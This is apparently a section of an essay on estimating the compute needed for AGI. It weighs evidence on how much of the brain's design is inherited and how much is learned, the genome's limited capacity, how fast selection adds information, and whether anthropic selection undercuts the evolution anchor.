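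Some circuits apparently need no practice. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert reported in 2024 raising zebrafish larvae in an anaesthetic that silenced their neurons while their brains were forming. Once the drug wore off, the fish could follow moving patterns.

An ability that appears late in development may depend little on experience. In a 1939 experiment, pigeons grew up in narrow tubes where they could not flap their wings. When the experimenter released them, they flew about as well as other pigeons of the same age.

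Byrnes gives a made-up example, loosely based on songbird research, that fits neither category. A bird inherits the ability to judge a good song but not to sing one, so it practises until its song meets its own standard. Every bird of the species ends up singing much the same song, although each learned it by trial and error.

How an ability arises therefore matters more for estimating compute than when it appears. Developers who had the bird's learning method and its inherited standard could reproduce the song using only the compute needed for practice.

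### The claim that most of the brain learns from scratch

Byrnes is unusually explicit in holding that learning supplies most of the brain's content. He says that a brain region learns from scratch if its signals are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. He originally put 96 percent of the human brain's volume in this class. In July 2024 he lowered the figure to "more than 90 percent" because he no longer counted the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, or the pallidum, a nearby structure. He still counts the cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. Together these make up about 80 percent of the brain's volume. He also still counts the cerebellum, which makes up about 10 percent.

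The other regions work from birth. They are mainly the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, and the hypothalamus, which controls hunger, thirst and other drives. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay that endorses this division, follows Byrnes in calling them the "steering subsystem" because they set the goals for the learning regions.

The learning regions are an even larger share of the brain by number of neurons, since the cortex and cerebellum alone have about 85 billion of the 86 billion. If Byrnes is right, the neuron count mostly measures a brain's capacity for learning and gives almost no information about the regions whose behaviour evolution specified in detail.

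Learning from scratch is compatible with a lot of inherited design. The genome can still determine which regions connect to each other, how synapses change with experience and how fast they change. Byrnes says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would fit his definition, though he doubts there are so many. Convolutional networks, for example, are designed to recognise images. Their wiring makes them detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image, but their weights start out random.

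One reader objected that a child has too much to learn in too little time to manage without a head start. Byrnes replied that the head start could be in the brain's wiring and learning rules instead of in learned content. The reader eventually accepted that a program learning from scratch might work much like a brain, but still doubted that the real cortex learns this way. The concession matters more for AGI than the remaining disagreement because developers need a program that works, whether or not the cortex learns the same way.

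One of Byrnes's reasons for his claim is that newborns seem to rely very little on the cortex. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. The brainstem can produce useful behaviour without the cortex. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away.

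Another reason to think much of the brain's ability is learned is that the cortex has a similar layout throughout, even though adults use different parts of it for vision, hearing, language and planning. Zador (2019) argues for the importance of inherited structure in *A critique of pure learning*, but agrees that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring. If every part runs roughly the same algorithm, the differences between them must come from what each part receives and learns.

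However, cortical layers vary in number, from three to more than six, and in thickness and long-range connections. Areas with a similar layout could also have inherited differences at a finer scale, just as two memory chips of the same model can hold different files. The genome is far too small to list individual synapses, which is a better reason to doubt that evolution encoded much content in them.

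Byrnes also cites the cerebellum's granule cells, which seem to combine nearby inputs at random. Cells further along can use a random mixture only by learning what it means. He says he can't be sure the fine wiring is random. Most of his confidence comes from years of using the hypothesis to explain facts about the brain and behaviour, and finding that it keeps working. That is a reasonable basis for his own research but weak evidence for anyone else, because he chose the facts and judged the explanations himself.

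Recent atlases of the brain's cells provide more independent support. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but fewer types. The preprint proposes the same split between learning and steering, and suggests that the learning regions grow by repeating similar modules. If so, evolution could have enlarged the human cortex without much new design. However, a region with few cell types could still inherit detailed wiring.

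### Rewired ferrets and the visual cortex of blind people

If the cortex is a general-purpose learner, the part that normally handles one sense should be able to handle another when its input changes. Researchers tested this by rewiring the brains of newborn ferrets. *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) describes how surgery can cause nerve fibres from the retina to grow into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals from the ears. The auditory cortex then receives signals from the eyes. Its cells come to respond to light, and together they form a map of the visual field.

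In normal visual cortex, cells that prefer edges at the same angle lie together in groups. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur imaged rewired auditory cortex in only four animals and found such groups there too, although the groups were arranged in a less orderly way.

These results don't show what the ferrets experienced. Neuroscientists had long thought that each sensory area produces one fixed kind of sensation, so activity in the auditory cortex should always be heard as sound. Georgia State University gives the example of pressing gently on a closed eyelid, which makes people see flashes of light.

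Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes a 2000 experiment by von Melchner, Pallas and Sur, who rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferrets to go left when a light appeared to the normal side and right when they heard a sound, then showed them a light that only the rewired side could process. The ferrets went left, although they should have gone right if they had experienced the light as a sound. They could also use the rewired pathway to tell wide stripes from narrow ones, though they saw less fine detail than with a normal visual pathway.

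Input determines much, but not all, of what a piece of cortex does. *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* (Pallas, Littman and Moore, 1999) reports that rewiring in ferrets changed the connections between the two hemispheres but not those from the thalamus to the cortex. Ferrets are born with very immature brains, so these experiments provide little evidence about how flexible the cortex is later in life.

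The ferret experiments are good evidence that evolution did not need a completely separate design for each sense. But a ferret's auditory cortex already has whatever learning rules evolution gave it, so the experiments don't show that the shared design was easy to find.

Blindness is a natural version of the experiment. In 1996 Sadato and colleagues found that blind people's primary visual cortex was active while they read Braille. This activity seems to help them read, since one woman blind from birth could no longer read Braille after a stroke damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain, although she could still feel the dots. Bedny and colleagues reported in 2011 that parts of the visual cortex in people born blind respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. This is perhaps the most striking case, because language is so unlike vision.

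Makin and Krakauer argued in 2023, against the usual interpretation, that such results mostly reveal abilities and connections the cortex already had, rather than a new function. A study of sighted adults gives them some support. After the volunteers had worn blindfolds for five days, their visual cortex responded to touch, and the response largely disappeared within a day of taking the blindfolds off. That is too fast for much new wiring to have grown. Even if Makin and Krakauer are right, the visual cortex can process more than vision, which fits the idea of a shared learning method.

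### Animals that are competent soon after birth

Zador draws nearly the opposite lesson from biology, arguing that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning algorithms because many animals have very little time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, a squirrel can jump between trees within months, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. He contrasts these animals with an image-recognition system that needed more than ten million labelled examples, as many as a child would receive by asking a question every second for much of a year.

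Deer mice are his best example of a complicated behaviour that parents do not teach. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. This rules out learning from the mother who raised them, but the pups could still learn through practice, guided by an inherited preference for a certain kind of burrow, as in Byrnes's example of birdsong.

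Zador explains why natural selection should favour inborn skill. A species that performed at 98 percent of its adult level at birth would outcompete an otherwise equal species that started at 50 percent and took a month to catch up, since more of its young would survive the month and they could breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it leads to better performance in the end, for instance because each generation finds food in different places.

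People are an extreme case of that trade-off. As Zador notes, humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, so spiders and colts are a weak guide to how much of a person's ability is inborn. No animal is born able to do the work people want from AGI, such as engineering or medicine. Zador replies that evolving a mouse's abilities was harder than getting from there to such work. Language and reasoning appeared very recently in evolutionary terms, and he knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. The basic organisation of the neocortex was in place about 100 million years ago, long before the 10 million years in which Erdil thinks the relevant abilities evolved.

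The two sides nearly agree about faces. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, people recognise face-like objects even in the womb. Zador adds that monkeys raised without seeing faces still preferred them when they first saw some. He concludes that evolution provides the basis for recognising faces, and that we learn particular faces from experience. But in 2017 Arcaro and colleagues found that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the patches of cortex that normally specialise in faces. The monkeys did have patches for hands, which they had seen, and they tended to look at hands more than faces.

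The two monkey results conflict on whether the preference for faces survives without experience. Both are compatible with Morton and Johnson's 1991 proposal that a simple inherited mechanism outside the cortex turns a newborn's eyes towards faces, and the cortex then learns from what the newborn sees. The mechanism could be as crude as a preference for two dark spots above a third. Only that preference would have had to evolve, and the cortex would learn the rest from experience.

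Zador's most important point for estimating compute is that training an artificial network from random weights has to do the work of both evolution and learning in a single run. In animals, evolution adjusts the genome over many generations, and learning adjusts the synapses within each life. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for the network's training as "supervised learning".

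If he is right, the lifetime anchor leaves out most of the data that produced a child's abilities, which would help explain why networks need more examples than children do. But he also thinks that artificial evolution of this kind may be much faster than natural evolution, so his argument does not imply that developers need anything near 1e41 FLOP.

### Raising newborns in controlled worlds

Most studies of young animals cannot separate inborn knowledge from fast learning, because nobody knows exactly what the animals have seen. Justin Wood and his colleagues avoid this problem by controlling everything that newly hatched chicks see. They hatch the chicks in darkness and move them to a chamber where two opposite walls are display screens. In a 2013 study, the screens showed each chick a single virtual object, rotating through only 60 degrees, for its first week.

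Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see and try to stay near it, so the researchers could test recognition without training the chicks. In the second week, the researchers showed the familiar object from a new angle on one screen and a different object on the other. The chicks tended to spend more time near the familiar object, even when the new view looked very different from anything they had seen. They had learned to recognise an object from many angles after seeing it from only a few.

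Pandey, Wood and Wood tested in 2023 whether a vision transformer, a general-purpose network that learns how the patches of an image relate to each other, could learn the same skill from the same views. They recreated the chambers in a video-game engine, moved a virtual chick around inside, and trained the network on the images the chick would have seen. The training used no labels, only the assumption that images close together in time probably show the same thing. The network learned to recognise the object across changes of view, as the chicks had, which suggests that chicks don't need much inborn knowledge of shape to do so.

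The comparison slightly favours the network. The researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled images to read out the network's answers, whereas the chicks chose for themselves which screen to approach. The network also had nothing like the inherited drive that makes a chick care about the object.

By contrast, a 2024 preprint by Wood and colleagues suggests that some knowledge is inherited. They raised chicks in a virtual world where objects jumped to a different place whenever they went out of sight. The chicks saw thousands of these impossible events and no normal ones, yet they behaved as if hidden objects stay where they are, just like chicks raised in a normal world. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could have picked up that expectation from this experience. This is probably the clearest case of inherited knowledge in any of these studies.

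Human infants have similar expectations, but nobody can control their upbringing in this way. In experiments that Baillargeon and colleagues published from 1985, infants watched a screen swing backwards towards a box behind it. They looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space the box occupied than when it stopped at the box. Five-month-olds did this, as did some infants aged three and a half months in later experiments. Critics replied that infants may look longer for simpler reasons, such as how familiar or interesting the movement is.

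Even if infants expect objects to be solid and permanent, they may have learned to. By three and a half months, a baby has been awake for roughly a thousand hours. In 2025 Garrido and colleagues trained a network to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos, and it learned to distinguish possible from impossible events. Even a version trained on only a week of video did better than chance. A few months of experience could therefore be enough in principle, though chicks apparently acquire their expectation in a different way, and infants may too.

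### Ordered activity in tissue that has never sensed anything

The most recent evidence for inborn structure comes from brain organoids, small lumps of tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. They contain several of the cell types of a developing brain, and their neurons connect and fire, but they have no eyes, ears or body. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues recorded neural activity in eight human organoids with chips that can take readings at 1,024 points at once.

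The organoids fired in bursts of a few hundred milliseconds, separated by quiet periods of up to several seconds. On average, about 28 percent of the recorded neurons fired at least twice in every burst, and these "backbone" neurons tended to peak in the same order each time. The order disappeared when the researchers shuffled the recorded spikes while preserving each neuron's average rate and the overall level of activity, so it was not a side effect of some neurons firing more than others.

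The researchers also found these sequences in slices of cortex from young mice, but not in flat cultures of separated mouse cortical neurons. The flat cultures had plenty of active neurons but had lost the three-dimensional organisation that tissue acquires as it grows. In the published version of the study, van der Molen and colleagues conclude that the sequences depend on an architecture the brain establishes as it develops, and that experience does not create them.

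The organoids support that conclusion better than the slices do. One slice shown in detail in the preprint came from a 13-day-old mouse. Mice start active whisking at 10 to 12 days, according to the preprint, so that mouse had probably begun to explore with its whiskers. The researchers also used a looser standard for the slices, counting neurons that fired in at least 70 percent of bursts.

The title of UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions for understanding the world* (2025) goes well beyond what the experiment showed. Neurons in the organoids fire in a consistent order, but nothing in the recordings connects that order with objects, places or any other feature of the world. An organoid has no behaviour, so nobody can test whether the order is useful.

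The sequences may be a starting point that experience later adapts. Earlier studies of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, found firing sequences in young rodents that resembled those the animals later used to represent a path. If the organoid sequences are such a starting point, that would count against Byrnes's description of the early cortex as sending out random signals. But his more important claim, that the signals are useless until the brain has learned to use them, is compatible with the organoid study's findings.

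### What people learn from other people

Some human abilities come from culture, which accumulated them over many generations, rather than from the genome or individual discovery. Nobody inherits arithmetic, for example, and a child working alone would not discover much of it. Comparing evolution's computation with that of one lifetime leaves out this cultural source.

Deaf people who grow up without access to a language provide some of the best evidence of how much difference language makes. In Nicaragua, some deaf adults have never learned a sign language and communicate with their hearing relatives through gestures they invented themselves. In 2011 Spaepen and colleagues tested four of them on numbers. All four lived among people who count, and they handled money. They could reliably match sets of up to three items, but their answers for larger sets were only approximately right. They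 evidently had a rough sense of quantity but lacked exact large numbers, which people normally acquire along with number words. The sample is very small, though a difference this basic is hard to attribute to chance.

Deaf children in Nicaragua also created a new sign language after special schools first brought many of them together in the late 1970s. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, with little success, but the children developed the sign language among themselves, and each new group of pupils learned it from the last. In 2004 Senghas, Kita and Özyürek compared how signers and hearing Spanish speakers described movement, such as a character rolling down a hill. The Spanish speakers usually made one gesture that combined the rolling with the descent. Signers who had joined the community later used separate signs for the two, one after the other, as spoken languages often do with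 words.

The children who made that change did not copy it from their elders, so something about how children learn must have contributed. But the full language took more than one generation to develop, and the first signers did not acquire it just by getting older. Pyers and Senghas found in 2009 that older signers, who had few signs for thoughts and beliefs, did worse than younger ones at predicting what a person with a mistaken belief would do. The older signers improved over the next two years as they learned more of those signs.

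We can put a generous limit on how much computation went into building human culture. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If every one of them had completed a childhood's worth of computation, the total would be:

1e11 people × 1e24 FLOP per person = 1e35 FLOP

That is a hundred billion times the lifetime anchor but only a millionth of Cotra's evolution anchor. The true figure for culture is much lower, because many people died young and nearly everyone thought mostly about other things. Developers also do not have to repeat this search, because they can train systems on what people have written. Culture therefore makes the lifetime anchor more plausible for systems that learn from people, but much less plausible for a system that must discover everything itself. No child has ever learned to do innovative science, which is Byrnes's standard for AGI, without other people's help.

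### What it would cost to find the learning rules

Adults have to learn most of what they know, since it includes a particular language, particular people and a trade. The evidence for inheritance concerns basic expectations about objects, drives such as the newborn's interest in faces, and the wiring and rules that let the cortex learn. Byrnes and Zador can both accept most of this, and disagree mainly about how hard the inherited part is to find.

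Byrnes expects understanding the brain's learning algorithms to be manageable, because a learning algorithm is usually much simpler than what it learns. For example, a fairly short training procedure can give an image-recognition network a huge number of detectors for textures and shapes that no engineer designed. He thinks researchers might understand the brain's algorithms within five years or might need a hundred, and he considers anyone who rules out the next 20 years overconfident. Zador emphasises that evolution selected the brain's wiring rules over hundreds of millions of years and quadrillions of animal lives. He thinks a machine will probably need a structure similar to the brain's to match human abilities.

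The compute needed for the search is the number of designs developers have to test multiplied by the compute needed to test each one. If every test took a full human childhood at 1e24 FLOP, a thousand tests would take 1e27 FLOP and a million would take 1e30.

Zador's view of the mouse suggests that the tests could need far less compute. A mouse has roughly a thousandth as many neurons as a person. If its brain does a thousandth as much computing, it runs at about 1e12 FLOP/s. A mouse takes about two months, or 5e6 seconds, to grow up, so simulating one mouse brain for that long would take 5e18 FLOP. Simulating a million would take 5e24 FLOP, less than it took to train GPT-4. If the human brain uses no principles that the mouse brain lacks, developers could do most of their searching at this scale and move to a larger system only when they had something that worked.

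This calculation leaves out the simulated world in which the mice would live, and it assumes that developers could recognise a design that will still learn well when it is a thousand times larger. The figure of a million tests is also an assumption. Studies of newborns can reveal which learning rules evolved, but the number of tests needed depends mainly on how many other rules would have worked as well, which those studies can't show.

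## How much evolution could write into the genome

The genome gives another way to judge how hard those learning rules were to find. Instructions for building a brain pass from one generation to the next mostly through DNA, whose capacity is easy to calculate. That capacity is small, so the inherited design must be compact. But even a compact design can take a long search to find, so the genome's small capacity doesn't show that AI developers could find an equally good design with little compute.

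### Why the genome cannot list the brain's connections

DNA is a chain of base pairs. Each base pair can take one of four forms, which is worth 2 bits of information, and the human genome has about 3.1 billion of them:

3.1e9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2e9 bits, or 775 megabytes

Perhaps a tenth of the genome is functional, meaning that changing it would affect the organism, although biologists disagree about the share. That would leave about 78 megabytes for the whole body, including the brain.

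Suppose the genome contained a list of the brain's connections. For each synapse, the list would have to identify the receiving neuron, and picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits. With the lowest common estimate of the number of synapses, the list would need:

1e14 synapses × 36 bits = 3.6e15 bits, or 450 terabytes

That is about 580,000 times the capacity of the entire genome and nearly six million times the capacity of the tenth that is functional. The list would still omit the strength of each synapse.

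Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Other estimates start from different assumptions, but all of them still find a gap. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts it at six orders of magnitude or more. *Lost in translation* counts only one bit per synapse, which is too little to specify where a connection goes, and still gets a total about 16,000 times what the genome can hold.

A genome can have room for the full wiring of a small nervous system. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose genome holds about 2e8 bits. A table showing which of its 302 neurons connect to which would take only about 9e4 bits, so the genome could hold more than 2,000 copies. The human genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

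The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain and for changing it with experience. A rule can be far shorter than a full description of what it produces. For instance, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can describe a grid of a hundred cells or a hundred billion. Growing axons find their targets partly by responding to marker molecules on other cells, so one rule can cover every cell that carries a given marker. The number of neurons is thus a poor measure of how much design had to evolve.

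The genome is too small to hold a large amount of arbitrary detail, such as a separate instruction for each synapse, but it can hold a short rule that produces the same enormous structure every time. *Lost in translation* therefore goes too far when it concludes from the genome's small size that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone.

### A small network that generates a larger one

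Simple wiring rules explain orderly structures well, but they don't explain how a spider can build a web or why a rat is born afraid of the smell of foxes. Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, therefore looked for compact rules that would make an artificial network good at a particular task before any training.

The method uses a large network, which stands for the brain and performs the task, and a smaller one, which stands for the genome and sets the large network's weights. Every unit in the large network has a label of ones and zeros, which loosely corresponds to the marker molecules on a real neuron. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates all of the large network's weights.

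The researchers gave the large network random weights and trained it briefly on the task. They then trained the small network to approximate the improved weights, used it to generate new starting weights for the large network, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times. The small network had too few parameters to store every weight, so it could only capture patterns that many connections shared.

The table shows the results for recognising images, where guessing would score 10 percent.

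| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the score fell to chance. The small network had therefore captured how the weights were arranged, not just their typical size. A network that played the video game BeamRider still performed very well at the start when the researchers compressed it about 3,500-fold.

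Compression also seemed to favour sensible solutions. In one task, a simulated cheetah earned a reward for moving forward quickly. With ordinary training, the cheetah often tumbled on its head or slid along on its back, whereas with compressed networks it ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when gravity was increased by half. However, the compression in this comparison was only about fivefold.

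The weights that the small network generated for one task did not always help with another. A network that started with weights generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. Weights generated for photographs did help with house numbers, as much as copying the original network in full. The early layers, which detect simple visual features, transferred best.

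These experiments show that a compact "genome" can encode real ability, but their 3,500-fold compression is less than a hundredth of the 580,000-fold compression that the human brain's wiring list would need. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the labels lengthen very slowly as the network grows, and that 34 binary digits would be enough to distinguish all 16 billion neurons in the cortex. A very small network could therefore generate the weights of a brain-sized one, but nobody has shown that the larger network would perform well.

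Another limit, more important for AGI, is that the compressed networks for photographs started at a higher level but then learned no faster than ordinary ones. If people mainly inherit a good way of learning, as Byrnes argues, the experiments compressed the wrong thing. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) comes closer to his view by compressing the rules for changing connections instead of the connections themselves.

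The experiments also provide little evidence about evolution's search, because the researchers trained both networks by gradient descent. In each round, what the large network learned went directly back into the small one. Animals cannot do this, since a skill that a parent learns does not change the DNA it passes on. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to networks whose connections form loops, as the brain's do, and gets equally good performance from far more compressible weights. It also relies on gradient descent and leaves evolutionary algorithms to future work.

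Even with gradient descent, the 322-fold shorter description took more work to find. For the digits, each of the 500 rounds used a sixth of the training images, for a total of about 83 passes through the full set. An ordinary network needed about 20 passes to reach 98 percent. The researchers were not trying to save compute, so a better procedure might narrow the difference.

### The genome as a generative model

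Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, offer a more general account of how so little DNA can produce a whole organism. They reject the popular idea that the genome is a blueprint, because hardly any stretch of DNA corresponds to a part of the body the way each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building. They also think "program" suggests an explicit series of instructions, which biologists do not find in DNA either.

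Their alternative is an analogy with an autoencoder, a type of neural network. The encoder compresses images, such as pictures of horses, through a layer with very few units, and the decoder reconstructs the images from that layer's output. To do this well, the network has to learn a compact code for what horses have in common. The decoder can then turn new values of that code into images of new horses. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA is the compact code, and embryonic development is the decoder.

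Some autoencoders store a range of likely values instead of exact ones, so each output differs a little. Mitchell and Cheney compare this with animals of the same species, which vary even when they have identical genes and grow up in nearly identical conditions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a later version of the genomic-bottleneck method that similarly generates a probability distribution for each weight.

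The design may be larger than 775 megabytes because the genome, like compressed code, is useless without its decoder. That decoder is a living cell, which grows into an embryo that builds more of the decoder. Much of an embryo's development depends on how molecules and cells behave anyway, so the DNA does not have to specify it. AI developers already have the human DNA sequence but cannot turn it into a working mind on a computer. A version of the design written in a programming language might be longer, because developers would have to spell out what cells do automatically, or much shorter, because a program needs no instructions for making blood or bone.

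Mitchell and Cheney offer an untested framework. One of the questions they leave open is how natural selection separates the genetic changes that made an animal successful from the many others it carries. How much searching evolution has to do depends heavily on the answer.

### How fast selection can add information

Selection adds information to a genome only when some individuals leave more offspring than others. Suppose each pair of parents has four young and two survive. If inherited differences alone determine which two, selection halves the candidates, which adds one bit. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a general limit that Worden derived in 1995. If each pair has N offspring, the species gains at most about log2(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, so 16 offspring would allow about three bits.

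Worden counts information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. For example, a species that changes from an even mixture of blue and brown eyes to all blue gains one bit. The limit applies to all traits together, so improvements in the brain leave less room for improvements in the immune system and other traits.

Copying errors use up some of this capacity. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky notes that about one base in 1e8 changes by mistake each time a mammal reproduces. Most changes that matter are harmful, and selection has to remove them as fast as they appear. He inferred that selection can maintain at most about 25 megabytes of information, but *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* reports that a simulation contradicted this limit.

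In 1999, the physicist David MacKay reached a very different conclusion about how fast evolution can write information into the genome. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies. If all the positions start out random, individuals have G/2 good ones on average, with a standard deviation of half the square root of G. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations. For a genome of 1e8 bits, the gain is roughly 4,000 bits in one generation.

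Sex lets gains on this scale continue. It shuffles the parents' genes, which restores much of the variation that selection has just removed and can bring together good mutations that arose in different individuals. Without sex, those individuals' descendants compete, the population soon consists of near copies of a few successful lines, and further progress has to wait for new mutations. MacKay found that such a population gains only about one bit per generation, while a population with sex can gain on the order of the square root of G bits.

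Worden considers MacKay's model absurd because fitness is not a sum of good parts. A cell's chemical reactions form chains in which every enzyme has to work, and an eye or a brain with one crucial part missing may be useless. The objection is strong for innovations that help only when they are complete, but weaker for gradual improvements. MacKay assumes only that the effects of many small changes to an existing design roughly add up. Multiplying the effects instead would make little difference in his model, because survival depends only on how individuals rank, and a product of positive factors ranks them the same way as the sum of the factors' logarithms.

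Worden's own example has a similar weakness. He imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits of design and evolves in ten stages, each raising fitness by 2 percent. One stage takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population, so all ten take about 1,300, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. He can think of no way for sex to speed this up, but he assumes that the stages must spread one after another. If each stage were useful on its own, sex would let them all spread at the same time, in not much more than 130 generations.

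Worden's limit also leaves out selection on sperm, which *No Speed Limit For Evolution* points out can change the next generation's genes without any animal dying or failing to reproduce. Worden admits that his derivation is not rigorous, though he expects any omissions to have small effects. The true rate probably depends on the trait. Worden is likely closer for tightly connected designs, and MacKay for traits that many genes each affect slightly.

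If our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about 6.5 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, about 260,000 generations have passed since. Even at three bits per generation, Worden's limit allows less than 100 kilobytes of new design for the whole body. At MacKay's rate, though, evolution could have rewritten the entire functional genome in that time, so his result puts no useful limit on what changed.

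Worden uses his limit to argue that very little of the human brain's design is new. He estimates that animals with brains have gone through 100 million generations. If brain design gained a tenth of a bit in each, the total is now at most ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. The human brain's rapid growth took only the last two million years. Worden counts 10,000 generations in that time, which would make each one last 200 years. The true number is nearer 80,000, but his conclusion still holds, because even at one bit per generation the gain would be 80,000 bits, less than 1 percent of ten million.

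If he is right, a human brain is mostly a larger version of another primate's. This supports part of the case for counting neurons, because extra neurons would account for most of the last step to human intelligence. It also fits Zador's view that a mouse's brain already has the principles that matter. But we can't tell from either claim how much searching evolution did to find the older design.

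### Why a short genome may still have been hard to find

How long it takes to find a short design depends on the feedback during the search, as with a combination lock. If the combination is 100 bits long and the lock gives no feedback until it opens, a burglar may have to try all 2^100 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If the lock clicks whenever a bit is right, the burglar needs only about 100 steps.

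Evolution must have had a great deal of feedback of this kind. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 1e30 and 1e40 creatures have lived on Earth. Even if each had been a new random design, 1e40 trials could be expected to find only about 133 bits, or 17 bytes, by chance, so nearly all of the brain's design must have accumulated through smaller steps that selection could preserve.

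An unguided search is shorter if many designs would work. *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype* (2020) measured this in a computer model of genes that regulate one another. The model allowed about 1e145 different networks, so specifying a particular one takes about 482 bits. But about one network in 1e16 was highly fit, so finding a highly fit one by chance was only as hard as guessing a 53-bit key. Under simulated selection, average fitness rose almost steadily at first and slowed sharply near the top. Nobody knows whether working brain designs are similarly common, or whether selection would improve them as steadily.

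The hardest step largely determines how much compute the whole search takes. The table uses Worden's ten million bits throughout and varies only the path. It assumes a test takes either 1e24 FLOP, for a human childhood, or 5e18 FLOP, for growing a simulated mouse brain.

| Path to the design | Tests needed | FLOP with human-sized tests | FLOP with mouse-sized tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rewards every correct bit | 1e7 | 1e31 | 5e25 |
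| The same, except for one jump of 40 bits | 1e12 | 1e36 | 5e30 |
| The same, except for one jump of 60 bits | 1e18 | 1e42 | 6e36 |
| No feedback until the whole design is right | about 10^3,000,000 | impossible | impossible |

A single jump of 60 bits, less than eight bytes, raises the total with human-sized tests from 1e31 FLOP to more than Cotra's estimate for all of evolution. The first row is also optimistic because it assumes a clear result from every test. If luck changes an animal's results by as much as their average value, detecting a 2 percent improvement takes about 2,500 tests, which would raise the total by more than three orders of magnitude.

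Large jumps are much more likely in large populations, so their role in evolution affects whether the evolution anchor should count all the worms. Worden puts the human breeding population about 200,000 years ago at around 10,000. Over 8,000 generations, a population of that size would total 80 million people, enough to find about 26 bits by chance even if each person were a new random design. A jump of 60 bits would almost certainly have had to happen among small, numerous animals. If evolution's path included such jumps, most of the computation in the evolution anchor may have been necessary; otherwise, far smaller populations could probably have found the same design.

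A short genome somewhat supports Byrnes's position, since a team of programmers could write a megabyte or so of design. His argument also doesn't require evolution's path to have been smooth, because people can reason about why a design fails and make several changes at once. Cotra's genome anchor is less flexible because it ties the number of training examples to the number of bytes in the genome, which assumes fairly informative feedback.

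People who expect a long search can accept the 775-megabyte figure and reply that a design can be compact because evolution spent so long refining it. They can also point to attempts to evolve neural networks on computers, which had not systematically discovered powerful new designs by 2023, according to *Complex computation from developmental priors*. This is weak evidence that such designs are hard to evolve, because those attempts used a tiny fraction of evolution's computation.

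The size of the genome doesn't show how hard human intelligence was to evolve, because DNA contains the design that worked and no record of how many others failed. Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. In one, a smooth series of improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life produce it. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 of those planets does. That much luck is equivalent to guessing about 3,300 bits correctly, which would take up just over 400 bytes of the genome.

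## Whether our own existence hides how hard the search was

Every species that asks how often life evolves human-level intelligence lives on a planet where it did, whether that happens on one planet with life in ten or only one in 10^1000. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because nobody can observe a world without observers. The physicist Brandon Carter, who introduced the idea into this debate, argued that scientists should allow for their own limits as living organisms, just as they already allow for the limits of their instruments (Carter 1983).

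Because of this effect, the evolution anchor may not be an upper bound. Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP covers the computation done by nervous systems on one planet where the search succeeded. If such a search succeeds on only one planet in a million, developers who repeated it once would almost certainly fail. They would need about a million attempts, or 1e47 FLOP, to expect one success. Erdil raises this problem in *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, and adds that the chance of success is very hard to bound and might be so small that the anchor is worthless.

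Most products of evolution don't have this problem. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, uses the example of sonar, which bats and dolphins evolved. Unlike human intelligence, sonar wasn't necessary for people to exist, so finding it on Earth is decent evidence that it isn't terribly hard to evolve.

### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

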